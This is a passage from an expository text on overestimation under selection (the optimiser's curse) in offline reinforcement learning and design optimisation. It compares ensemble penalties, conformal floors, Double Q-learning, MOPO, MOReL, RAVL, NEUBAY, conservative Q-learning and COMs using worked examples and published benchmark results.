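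A decision maker also compares options, so shared errors that are the same for every action cancel out, and only those that differ between actions can mislead her choice. In Zerhoudi's data, the shared errors that differed between actions made up 21 per cent of the original variance.

Comparing old predictions with real outcomes can reveal some of the shared error. Zerhoudi estimated the bias for each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, but the disagreement among the models did not change.

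### Keeping the models independent

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses a fixed set of records to train a policy for a series of decisions. Many of its algorithms use an ensemble to predict the total future reward of each action. Each model's training target is the immediate reward plus a prediction of the reward that will follow.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found a flaw in the common practice of giving every model the same cautious target. With independent targets, the algorithm carries each model's deviation through the calculation and measures the disagreement at the end, which can't be negative. With shared targets, it measures the disagreement at each step, then adds the results using weights that may be negative. If two steps have disagreements of 1 and 2 and weights of 1 and −0.7, the total is −0.4, so subtracting it as a penalty raises the score.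 This happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 simulated problems.

The tests also included a simulated four-legged robot that has to find its way through mazes. With independent targets, the robot scored 72.6 on one of the hardest tasks using 64 networks and 46.8 using four, compared with 39.6 for the best earlier method cited in the paper. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on these mazes. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights need less computation, but they failed with most settings.

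Independent training was not enough when the data were narrow, such as those from an expert who never made a bad move. Ghasemipour and colleagues think an ensemble can't predict the value of bad actions if the data contain none. In such cases they added a term that directly lowers the predicted value of unfamiliar actions.

Later work raises the same concern about diversity. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers models that replace slow engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) says that ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers, may also lack diversity.

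### The right shape but the wrong scale

Even when disagreement is larger for the right actions, its size may mean little. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for linear models with more features than records. Training fits the records exactly and leaves the random starting weights unchanged in any direction the records don't cover. If the starting weights have standard deviation α, the ensemble's standard deviation for an action is

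α × (length of the part of the action's features that the records don't cover)

The exact Bayesian answer is the same, with α replaced by τ, the prior standard deviation of the true coefficients. The ensemble therefore gives the right relative uncertainties, but the analyst sets their scale when she picks a starting value for training. If α is 0.1 and τ is 1, every standard deviation is a tenth of the correct size.

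An analyst could correct this with a λ ten times as large, but she would have to know she needed it. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) searched for the best settings on 12 simulated robot tasks. The best penalty weights ranged from 0.2 to 39, partly because the tasks favoured different measures of disagreement. Tuning the weight, the type of penalty and two other settings for each task raised the average score from 34 to 65.

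Ensemble disagreement is still hard to turn into a reliable penalty. *UNIQ* (2026) rescales it for each task because its scale varies between tasks. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says such penalties need careful tuning, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the policy worse. The measure may also include more than ignorance about the model. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that an ensemble's total variance also includes ordinary randomness in outcomes, which more data would not reduce.

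### Is the uncertainty right for the chosen action?

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if the actual errors are as large as it implies. It can be calibrated on average and still be far too small for the action that a search selects.

Lu and colleagues trained policies without a penalty and kept those that exploited the model's errors most. They then checked how well the ensemble's disagreement ranked the model's errors in the situations these policies reached. For one simulated robot, the rank correlation was 0.82 on ordinary data from other policies but only 0.61 on data from the exploiting policies. For another robot, it was 0.79 on both.

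Other uncertainty estimates can fail in the same way. A *Gaussian process* starts with a prior over whole curves, which specifies how closely the values of two actions are related at a given distance, and then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the shop knows demand exactly at $10. With a common form of this prior, the standard deviation of demand at a distance d from that price is

τ × √(1 − e^(−d²/ℓ²))

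where τ is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the distance over which demand changes substantially. At $15, the result is 0.80τ if ℓ is $5 and 0.20τ if ℓ is $25. Sales between $8 and $10 may not reveal which is right. If the whole prior is correct, the posterior needs no correction for selection, as Dawid pointed out. If ℓ is too large, the shop will be overconfident about exactly the distant prices that a search might pick.

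The ridge formula is also Bayesian, with a prior centred on zero for each coefficient. In the agency's example, the heavy penalty corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 0.1, although the true effect of the score is 1, so the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.07 when the error is 0.50. The light penalty corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 1, which makes the formula's uncertainty of 0.29 reasonable.

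A bound that holds for every action at once, like Chernozhukov and colleagues', avoids the selection problem. *Bayesian Optimization with Lower Confidence Bounds for Minimization Problems* (2025) assumes such a bound on a model and uses it to derive a bound on the cost of every candidate. Anyone using this result still has to justify the assumption that the model's bound is wide enough.

### Conformal prediction after a search

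*Conformal prediction* needs no prior and works with any model. The analyst tests the model on held-back cases and finds, for example, the amount that its overprediction exceeds in only 20 per cent of them. She subtracts that amount from each new prediction to get a floor. If new cases come from the same population, their outcomes will fall below the floor at most about 20 per cent of the time.

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that this guarantee, too, holds only on average. It also covers outcomes rather than true values, so the floor allows for chance variation in outcomes as well as uncertainty about the true value. The guarantee can easily fail for a candidate selected for its high score. If a model badly overpredicts a fraction p of candidates and those get the highest scores, the top-scoring of N candidates is one of them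 with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1 per cent and N is 100, this probability is 63 per cent.

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, tested this on design problems where they knew the true value of every candidate. A conformal floor with a nominal failure rate of 20 per cent worked on random candidates, but failed for up to 99 per cent of the candidates the model selected. In another test, two ridge models each overpredicted about 25 per cent of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. When each model picked the candidate it rated highest out of 1,000, one never overpredicted its pick by more than the tolerance, while the other always did.

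Their solution is to test the selection process itself. The analyst draws a random pool of candidates, lets the model choose one, measures only that one, and repeats. With the same 120 measurements as the conformal floor, this gave floors that failed at most 15 per cent of the time. The result applies only to that model and way of drawing candidates, and the analyst must be able to measure new candidates, not just consult past records. Fannjiang and colleagues' weighted conformal method is an alternative when the past data overlap with the candidates the search proposes.

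Even a valid range does not determine the choice. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to use a set of outcomes that contains the true one with probability 1 − α. They minimise

worst loss inside the set + α × (extra loss in the worst case outside it)

Suppose α is 5 per cent. A treatment with a worst loss of 10 inside the set and 1,000 outside scores 59.5, while one with 30 inside and 50 outside scores 31. The rule therefore picks the second, although the first has the smaller worst loss inside the set. The proof assumes that the probability holds for each case separately, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee.

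### Tests on a spare-parts network

The most useful test of a score is the quality of the decisions it leads to. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (Maragno, Caserta and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test at Amazon, which wants some warehouses to supply spare parts to groups of others. Calculating the exact value of one group takes between 10 minutes and 24 hours, so the researchers did this for 3,513 groups and trained models to predict the values of the rest.

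They trained five graph neural networks, which take the links between sites into account, on resampled data. They then searched for the best way to group 246 warehouses, scoring each group by either the mean or the 30th percentile of the five predictions. They did the same with XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, and calculated the exact savings from every final warehouse network. The next table compares those savings with those from a warehouse network built only from groups whose value had been calculated exactly.

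| Model and score | Improvement in exact savings | Selected groups that were overestimated | Average error for selected groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, mean | 17.4% | 76% | +8.7% |
| XGBoost, 30th percentile | 21.9% | 39% | −1.9% |
| Graph networks, mean | 25.4% | 68% | +6.1% |
| Graph networks, 30th percentile | 30.5% | 28% | −2.4% |

Overestimation is easy to reduce, so the higher exact savings are the better evidence that the penalty led to better networks. The mean and the 30th percentile both use five models, so averaging can't explain the difference. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have shown this difference, because on held-out groups the graph networks explained 95.5 per cent of the variance with the mean and 95.4 per cent with the 30th percentile.

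Maragno and colleagues ran each version six times and call the differences descriptive. The gains from the penalty, 4.5 and 5.1 percentage points, are about three and four standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance in the training or the search. But every run used the same warehouses and the same 3,513 groups, so the gain could be different for another company. Switching from XGBoost to graph networks helped more than the penalty did, by 8 to 9 points.

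They also calculated exact values for 300 new groups that the search had visited. The mean prediction was only 0.4 per cent too high for randomly chosen groups, but 9.8 per cent too high for groups from the top 5 per cent of scores. The 30th percentile was lower than the mean by 2.2 percentage points for the random groups and by 12.9 for the top ones. The models therefore disagreed more about the top-scoring groups, where their mean was also more inflated, so a penalty based on that disagreement would lower the inflated scores more.

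When Maragno and colleagues withheld all groups centred in the Southeast from the training data, the share of variance the models explained there fell from 95.5 to 34.3 per cent. All five models lacked the same information, so their agreement about that region would be poor evidence that they were right.

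## What happens when decisions follow one another?

The executive funds a project and then waits for the result. A robot crossing a room makes hundreds of choices, and each one affects which choices it faces next. *Reinforcement learning* covers methods for learning a policy for such a series. The situation at each step is the *state* (the robot's position and speed, say). An action brings an immediate *reward* and leads to a new state, so

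value of an action = reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If an action brings a reward of 2 and the best next action is worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 the first action is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.

A learner that doesn't know the true values has to put estimates into this formula. *Q-learning*, a standard method, repeatedly moves each action's estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. It therefore applies the greedy rule every time it updates an estimate, as well as when it finally picks an action.

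### How overestimation passes backwards

Suppose a robot chooses among three actions ten times in a row. Every reward is 0 and all three actions lead to the same next state, so every true value is 0. Each estimate has its own normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and the discount factor γ is 1 for now.

At the tenth and last choice, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, as in Smith and Winkler's example. At the ninth choice, the learner counts that 0.85 as the value of what comes next, so the three estimates average 0.85 each and the highest averages 1.70. Each earlier choice adds another 0.85, and by the first choice the highest estimate averages about 8.5. If the series never ends, the overestimate settles at 0.85/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 8.5 when γ is 0.9 and 85 when it is 0.99.

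The robot loses nothing if it overestimates all its options equally. But suppose it could also stop at the first choice and collect a reward of 5. Continuing is worth 0 but looks worth about 8.5, so the robot usually continues, and when it does, its regret is 5.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a main reason why Q-learning often failed when combined with neural networks. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions in the next state, each update is then too high on average by

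γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

They worked out when overestimation would prevent a robot from reaching a goal with a reward of 1. The robot navigates by moving to states with higher values. The true value is multiplied by γ with each step away from the goal, so the differences between neighbouring states shrink too, and far from the goal a small overestimate can make the worse of two states look better. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each, they expect learning to fail if ε is above about 0.0094, even with the best choice of γ.

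They also tested a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle. Their most successful method failed completely when γ was 0.98. With one type of neural network, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Errors that aren't random can also cause overestimation. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, fitted a curve to the exact values of each of ten equally good actions, using different states for each action. The curves were wrong between the fitted points, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value in almost every state.

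### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Van Hasselt proposed a remedy that works like sample splitting. The learner keeps two sets of estimates, A and B, based on separate experience. It uses A to choose the best next action and B to value that action.

This *double estimator* has the opposite bias. On average it gives the true value of the action chosen using A, which cannot exceed the true value of the best action. It is therefore too low, on average, by exactly the expected regret of choosing with A. Suppose three actions are worth −0.8, 0 and 0.8, and every estimate has a standard error of 1. The best action is worth 0.8, but the highest estimate in one set averages 1.10 and the double estimator averages 0.47. If all three actions were equally good, the expected regret would be zero and the double estimator would be unbiased.

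Double Q-learning keeps two sets of value estimates, A and B. Each new experience updates one of them at random, using the other set's estimate of the next state's value. Van Hasselt proved that both sets converge to the correct values under standard conditions, including unlimited experience of every action.

"Double Q-learning" compared Q-learning with double Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible $1 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, and the option to stop playing for $0. Each bet returns the player to the same table, so Q-learning uses its highest estimate when it updates the value of any bet. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different learning rate reduced that to about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster.

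In another test, an agent had to cross a small grid while receiving random rewards. After 10,000 steps, the two methods' estimates of the starting state's value were about equally far from the truth, but Double Q-learning had found much better policies. A method can therefore reduce regret without making its estimates much more accurate.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later applied the idea to DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari video games with Q-learning. DQN already kept an older copy of its network, so they chose actions with the current network and valued them with the older copy. The two networks are not independent, so this only partly separates choosing an action from valuing it. DQN's values were consistently too high in the six games they show, sometimes enormously. In two games with extreme overestimation, its scores fell as the overestimation set in. The double version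 learned more steadily and scored much higher in several games.

### Learning a simulator from records

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of records, so it can't correct an overvalued action by trying it. Some methods, such as conservative Q-learning, lower the estimated values of unfamiliar actions directly. Others use the records to train a simulator that predicts the next state and reward, then let the agent practise in it. There the agent can try any action, but it may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

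Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract an uncertainty penalty from every simulated reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty of the simulated step

Their proof starts from the difference between a policy's total reward in the simulator and in reality. This equals γ times the sum, over all simulated steps, of the error in the value of the next state. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as γ times that error, the penalised total cannot exceed the true one. Choosing the policy with the highest penalised total then gives

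true value of chosen policy ≥ true value of any policy − 2λ × total uncertainty along that policy's simulated runs

This extends the earlier result for a single choice, where regret was at most 2λ times the standard deviation for the best action. Yu and colleagues add that their method recovers the best policy if the simulator is perfect and its uncertainty is zero.

The theoretical penalty can be severe. If the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.99, Yu and colleagues' formula gives a λ of 99. An error of 0.01, measured as the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, then incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost as large as the largest reward. In practice, nobody knows the simulator's true error. Yu and colleagues train an ensemble of simulators, each of which also predicts how noisy the next state is, and use the largest of these noise estimates as the uncertainty. They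 admit that this has no theoretical guarantee, and they choose λ by tuning.

The method averaged 36.7 with the penalty and 23.5 without it across 12 datasets from D4RL, a public collection of records from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The penalised version did better on 11 of the 12 datasets. In another test, the records showed a two-legged robot, the half-cheetah, running, but the new task rewarded jumping. The penalised policy scored 4,017, the unpenalised one 2,971 and the best run in the records 1,809, so a policy trained with a penalty can still outperform the behaviour in its data.

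*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. If its four simulators disagree about a step by more than a set threshold, the simulated run moves to a halt state with a low reward and stays there. Suppose a risky route includes one step over the threshold and then earns 10, while a safe route earns 5. A penalty of 3 would still leave the risky route ahead, 7 to 5, but the halting rule stops the run before it earns the 10.

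MOReL averaged 64.4 on the 12 D4RL datasets and MOPO averaged 36.6, though the two also used different learning algorithms. Without the halting rule, MOReL often did as well as earlier methods at first, but on three of the four simulated robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred rounds of training. Kidambi and colleagues think the policy had begun to exploit errors in the simulator.

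### What happened with a perfect simulator

If simulator errors were the whole problem, a better simulator should help. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned simulator with the true one and keeping the rest of the training procedure. The true simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and a newer method called MOBILE fall to zero. Sims and colleagues argue that the methods then become the same unpenalised procedure, so one set of runs can represent them all.

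The next table gives average scores over three datasets for each simulated robot. RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned simulator | Unpenalised, true simulator | RAVL, learned simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

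With the true simulator, the existing method's score fell by more than 80 per cent on five of the nine datasets and by 22 and 31 per cent on two others. It hardly changed on the two remaining datasets, both for the half-cheetah.

They attribute this to the simulated runs being too short. Errors build up over a long run in a learned simulator, so these methods usually start from a recorded state and simulate only a few steps (one or five in the settings Sims and colleagues tried). Some states can then be reached only at the last step of a run, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states.

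Suppose the records cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, and a robot moves at most one position per step. Each run starts at a recorded position and lasts five steps, so it can reach position 15 only at its end. Training uses the value of position 15 to update the value of position 14, but no run takes an action from position 15, so nothing corrects its value. If that value is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the error adds 99 to the value of moving towards position 15 from position 14, and about 98 from position 13. The policy therefore learns to head for position 15. A neural network tends to give similar values to neighbouring positions, so raising the value at 14 can raise it at 15 too, and the values can keep growing.

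Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a simple two-dimensional world where they knew the correct values. Full runs lasted 30 steps, but they trained the policy on runs of ten steps. Even with the true simulator, the learned values grew without limit and the final policy ignored the rewards. The policy succeeded when they inserted the correct values at only the edge-of-reach states (0.4 per cent of the states in training).

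They also checked whether false rewards could explain the failure with learned simulators. Without a penalty, the estimated values rose above 10 billion. With a γ of 0.99, rewards would have to be about 100 million per step to explain such values. The simulated rewards averaged between 2 and 5 and were no higher than the true ones.

### Moving the penalty to the values

Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state in the training target. The estimates differ most for states whose values the networks have never trained on, so using the lowest penalises the edge-of-reach states. All the networks share this target, a practice that Ghasemipour and colleagues criticised, but RAVL adds a term to the training objective that keeps the networks diverse.

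With learned simulators, RAVL averaged 77.3 over all 12 D4RL datasets and MOBILE averaged 80.0. RAVL came close without any penalty for simulator uncertainty, and it kept working with the true simulator. However, Sims and colleagues retuned RAVL's diversity setting for the true simulator, whereas MOBILE's penalty weight has no effect when the simulator is true.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the earlier penalties worked largely by accident. A simulator's uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so a penalty meant for simulator errors keeps the policy away from both. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence that short runs cause the failure. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was only 0.27 to 0.49.

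The conclusion is also too broad if it includes MOReL. Kidambi and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and planned over 400 or 500 steps, so the experiment with short runs does not show that their original method would fail with a perfect simulator. The collapse they saw without the halting rule may well have come from simulator errors.

Sims and colleagues accept that simulator errors can matter elsewhere, since the simulators for these benchmarks are very accurate over short runs. In tests where the agent saw only images, they kept a penalty for simulator uncertainty alongside RAVL because the penalty improved the results.

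The optimiser's curse is present under either explanation, because the policy favours whatever the learner overestimates. But a penalty has to measure uncertainty about the quantity that is wrong. Here the error was in the value of the final state, which a perfect simulator did not reveal.

### Longer runs and no penalty

If short runs cause the trouble, longer ones might make the penalty unnecessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* develops this idea in a method called NEUBAY. NEUBAY trains 100 simulators and treats them as equally likely versions of the world. Each practice run uses a single simulator, and the agent learns the policy with the best average result. The agent remembers what has happened so far in the run, so it can work out which kind of world it is in and adapt.

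The paper illustrates the advantage with a choice between two slot machines, repeated 100 times. The records show that one machine pays out half the time, but contain nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the known machine. The Bayesian agent tries the unknown one for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. If the unknown machine's payout rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, knowing which machine is better would raise the average payout from 0.5 to 0.625 per round. The Bayesian agent gets somewhat less because it spends some rounds finding out. For a single round there would be no advantage, since both machines have an expected payout of 0.5.

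Longer runs help because they give less weight to the estimated value of the final state. After H simulated steps, the learner updates an action's value towards

discounted sum of H simulated rewards + γᴴ × estimated value of the best action in the final state

If that last estimate is 100 too high and γ is 0.99, the error adds 95 to the total after five steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512. In longer runs, however, the simulated states drift away from reality. NEUBAY therefore ends a run when the simulators' predictions differ more than they do for any step in the records, but it doesn't lower any reward because of that difference. Its runs often last between 64 and 512 steps.

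When a stricter limit on disagreement shortened the runs, the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the estimated values rose far above the actual results. This supports the diagnosis of Sims and colleagues. The average was also higher with 20 simulators (71.6) than with five (65.9).

The next table compares NEUBAY with the best penalised or otherwise conservative method on each benchmark. For the last two rows, the comparison includes only methods that use a simulator.

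| Benchmark | Number of datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, running and hopping robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, same robots with less varied data | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot arm handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a four-legged robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The paper calls NEUBAY competitive, which is fair for the first row but too favourable for the last. NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and the improvement was statistically significant on three of those seven.

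NEUBAY's success depended on the data. It was among the best methods on five of the 11 datasets from poor policies, where copying past behaviour would work poorly, and on five of the seven from moderately good policies with reasonably varied actions. It was among the best on only three of the 15 datasets with narrow data from moderately good policies. The paper suggests that 100 simulators may not represent the uncertainty well enough in such cases.

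Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a more direct test, because the rest of the method stays the same. On the 12 D4RL datasets, a small penalty hardly changed the average score (from 80.1 to 80.4), while the largest one lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between datasets, though. On one set of hopper records, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes, every penalty tested lowered the average score, so narrow data alone doesn't guarantee that a penalty will help.

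These scores are also hard to achieve with records alone, because the researchers chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies in the true environment. This is common practice, and the methods they compared it with did the same. A hospital or factory that uses offline learning because trials are dangerous could not tune its policy this way.

Other recent methods still use the older approach. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's reward penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated runs at uncertain steps, much as MOReL does, but gives a reward of zero from then on instead of a large negative one. The NEUBAY paper recommends its own method where the agent can safely adapt as it goes, and suggests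 restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

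## What do conservative training objectives do?

Ensemble disagreement is hard to turn into a reliable penalty, partly because all the models can make the same mistake. An analyst can avoid measuring uncertainty by using a *conservative objective*, which trains the model to give lower scores to actions unlike those in the data. The analyst then picks the action with the highest score.

### Lowering the scores that a search finds

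Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, developed a version for design problems, such as finding a better protein or robot shape from records of past experiments. Their conservative objective models (COMs) are neural networks trained to minimise

½ × average squared error on the data + α × (average prediction for designs found by a search − average prediction for recorded designs)

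The first term fits the model to the recorded data, as in ordinary training. The second uses designs found by a search, which starts from recorded designs and changes each one in 50 small steps, always in the direction that raises the model's current prediction fastest. The model probably overrates the resulting designs. Training therefore lowers their predictions and raises those for recorded designs, so that the model doesn't underrate everything. The search is then repeated, because the changed model may overrate different designs.

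To choose a new design, Trabucco and colleagues start from the best recorded one and take 50 steps towards higher predictions from the trained model. They use the same number of steps as in training so that the search stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

The weight α is hard to set by hand because the right value depends on the scale of the outcomes. The training procedure therefore adjusts α to keep the gap in brackets within a chosen limit τ.

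They prove that with a large enough α, the predictions at the ends of these searches are, on average, no higher than the true values. The proof assumes smooth functions and a simplified theory of how neural networks learn. The guarantee is for the average over searches from all the recorded designs, so the prediction for the one design finally chosen could still be too high.

### A false peak and a real one

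Suppose the shop has charged $8, $9 and $10, and earned a profit of $80, $90 and $100 a day. Its model is a straight line up to $10, with a slope that can change above $10. The records don't determine the slope above $10, so ordinary training might continue the same line and predict a profit of $150 at $15, the highest price the shop would consider. If the true profit at $15 is $40, a shop following the greedy rule would charge $15 and earn $110 less than predicted and $60 less than it earned at $10.

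Now suppose the shop uses conservative training with τ set to $10. The search climbs from each recorded price to $15, where the prediction is $60 above the recorded average of $90. Training reduces this gap to $10 by lowering the slope above a price of $10 until the line is flat there. The model fits the records as well as before because none of them are above that price. A search from $10 finds nothing better, so the shop keeps its price and avoids the false peak at $15.

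But the true profit at $15 could have been $150. The records would be the same, so training would give the same flat line, and the shop would miss out on $50 a day. With τ at $30, the model would predict $120 at $15 and the shop would raise its price in both cases, gaining $50 a day in this case and losing $60 a day in the earlier one.

A better training method can't always solve this problem. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof by Balkanski and Singer about a family of cost functions with values between 0 and 1. A model can learn these functions accurately on average from a manageable number of samples. But when there are many dimensions, no method can use such samples to guarantee a choice whose cost is much less than 0.5 above the minimum.

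### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already used the same idea for series of decisions. They keep the usual training target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and add

α × (average value of the actions a policy would take − average value of the recorded actions)

Both averages are over recorded states. In the main version, each action's weight in the first average grows exponentially with its current estimated value, so training mostly lowers the highest estimates.

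The effect is easy to calculate for a single decision with a separate value for each action. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

learned value = average recorded reward − α × (policy's share of the action / data's share − 1)

Suppose 90 per cent of the records show action A, which averages 5, and 10 per cent show action B, which averages 6. The policy always picks B, and α is 0.05. The learned value of B is 6 − 0.05 × (1/0.1 − 1) = 5.55, which is lower than its recorded average. The learned value of A is 5 − 0.05 × (0 − 1) = 5.05, which is higher than its recorded average.

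The lower-bound guarantee therefore covers the policy's average value, not the value of every action. For a fixed policy and a large enough α, the policy's estimated value at each recorded state is no higher than its true value, with a probability chosen in advance. Noisier data require a larger α. If the analyst leaves out the step that raises the values of recorded actions, the bound covers every action, but the estimates are lower than they need to be.

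The proof assumes that the records include every action at each recorded state, so it doesn't directly cover actions that nobody has tried. If the policy is learned at the same time, the proof also assumes that it changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks for future work.

They also checked the estimates on three sets of records from a simulated hopping robot. The next table shows the estimated value of the learned policy minus its true value.

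| Records | Conservative Q-learning | Version that bounds every action | Lowest of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | +24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | +2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | +885,000 |

Taking the lowest of 20 estimates still gave values that were far too high here, while conservative Q-learning's estimates were below the true values but fairly close to them. Conservative Q-learning also produced better policies on some hard tasks. In one medium-sized maze it scored 61, while all five methods it was compared with scored 0.

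### Staying close to past data

Other methods restrict the choice instead of changing the scores. In reinforcement learning, some keep the policy's action probabilities close to those in the records. In design, some train a generative model on the recorded designs and search only among designs to which the model assigns high probability. Trabucco and colleagues argue that such models are hard to train well when the designs are complex.

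Conservative Q-learning also keeps the policy close to the data, though less directly. Kumar and colleagues show that it is equivalent to maximising the policy's recorded reward minus a penalty for departing from past behaviour. For a single decision, the penalty is α times the sum, over all actions, of

(policy's share − data's share)² / data's share

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this sum as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

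In the example with actions A and B, the best policy under this penalty picks B with probability 0.1 + 0.045/α, up to a maximum of 1. If α is 0.1, it picks B only 55 per cent of the time, however many records show that B is better. An uncertainty penalty, by contrast, shrinks as the number of records grows. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and λ is 2, A scores 4.3 and B scores 4.0 with ten records, so the rule picks A. With 1,000 records and the same averages, A scores 4.9 and B scores 5.8, so it picks B.

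Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, generalise this comparison. They show that a penalty for leaving past behaviour is an uncertainty penalty that assumes the largest possible error for any departure. A better estimate of uncertainty would allow a smaller penalty. Their version of the method simply copies past behaviour once α reaches 1 − γ, which is only 0.01 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The method may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

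Their experiments in a small grid world matched this theory. They also tested the stay-close approach with neural networks on four simple video games, using 500,000 recorded steps for each. It copied good players well and could improve somewhat on more random ones. But in *Freeway* it hardly did better than copying, while a method with no penalty played almost perfectly when the records contained a moderate amount of random play.

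Conservative Q-learning has a similar weakness. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random records for two simulated robots and found that scores fell as the share of random records grew.

Buckman and colleagues expected that better uncertainty estimates for neural networks would replace methods that keep the policy close to the data, including conservative Q-learning. In 2020 they thought no usable estimates existed, which in their view left these methods as the only option with theoretical support. In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues also called uncertainty estimates for complex models difficult and unreliable, and used conservative training with a learned simulator instead. Ensembles have since improved, but the disagreement between their members still needs careful rescaling, so the prediction has not yet come true.

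### Tests on designs

*Design-Bench* (2022) is a collection of design problems from biology, materials science and robotics. In the standard test, each method proposes 128 designs and its score is the true value of the best one.

Trabucco and colleagues tested COMs on seven tasks from this collection. COMs had a normalised average score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble and 0.750 for a single ordinary model. But COMs made their largest gain, about 1.3 times the best earlier score, on Hopper Controller, where the design is a neural network that controls a hopping robot. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) excludes this task because of a fault in how it rescales designs or scores, and notes that other recent studies also exclude it. The 2021 average includes this task, so it is weak evidence for COMs.

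Qian and colleagues compared 25 methods on five of the other tasks, taking most of the older methods' results from an earlier paper that used the same test. The next table gives average scores over eight runs for two tasks where the design is the shape of a four-legged robot. A score of 0 matches the worst design in the full benchmark data, and 1 matches the best. The methods see only part of this data.

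| Method | Ant robot | D'Kitty robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best design in the records | 0.565 | 0.884 |
| Ordinary model | 0.273 | 0.853 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.306 | 0.875 |
| Ensemble, lowest prediction | 0.282 | 0.884 |
| Model inversion networks (generative) | 0.906 | 0.939 |
| Diffusion model (generative) | 0.908 | 0.930 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 |

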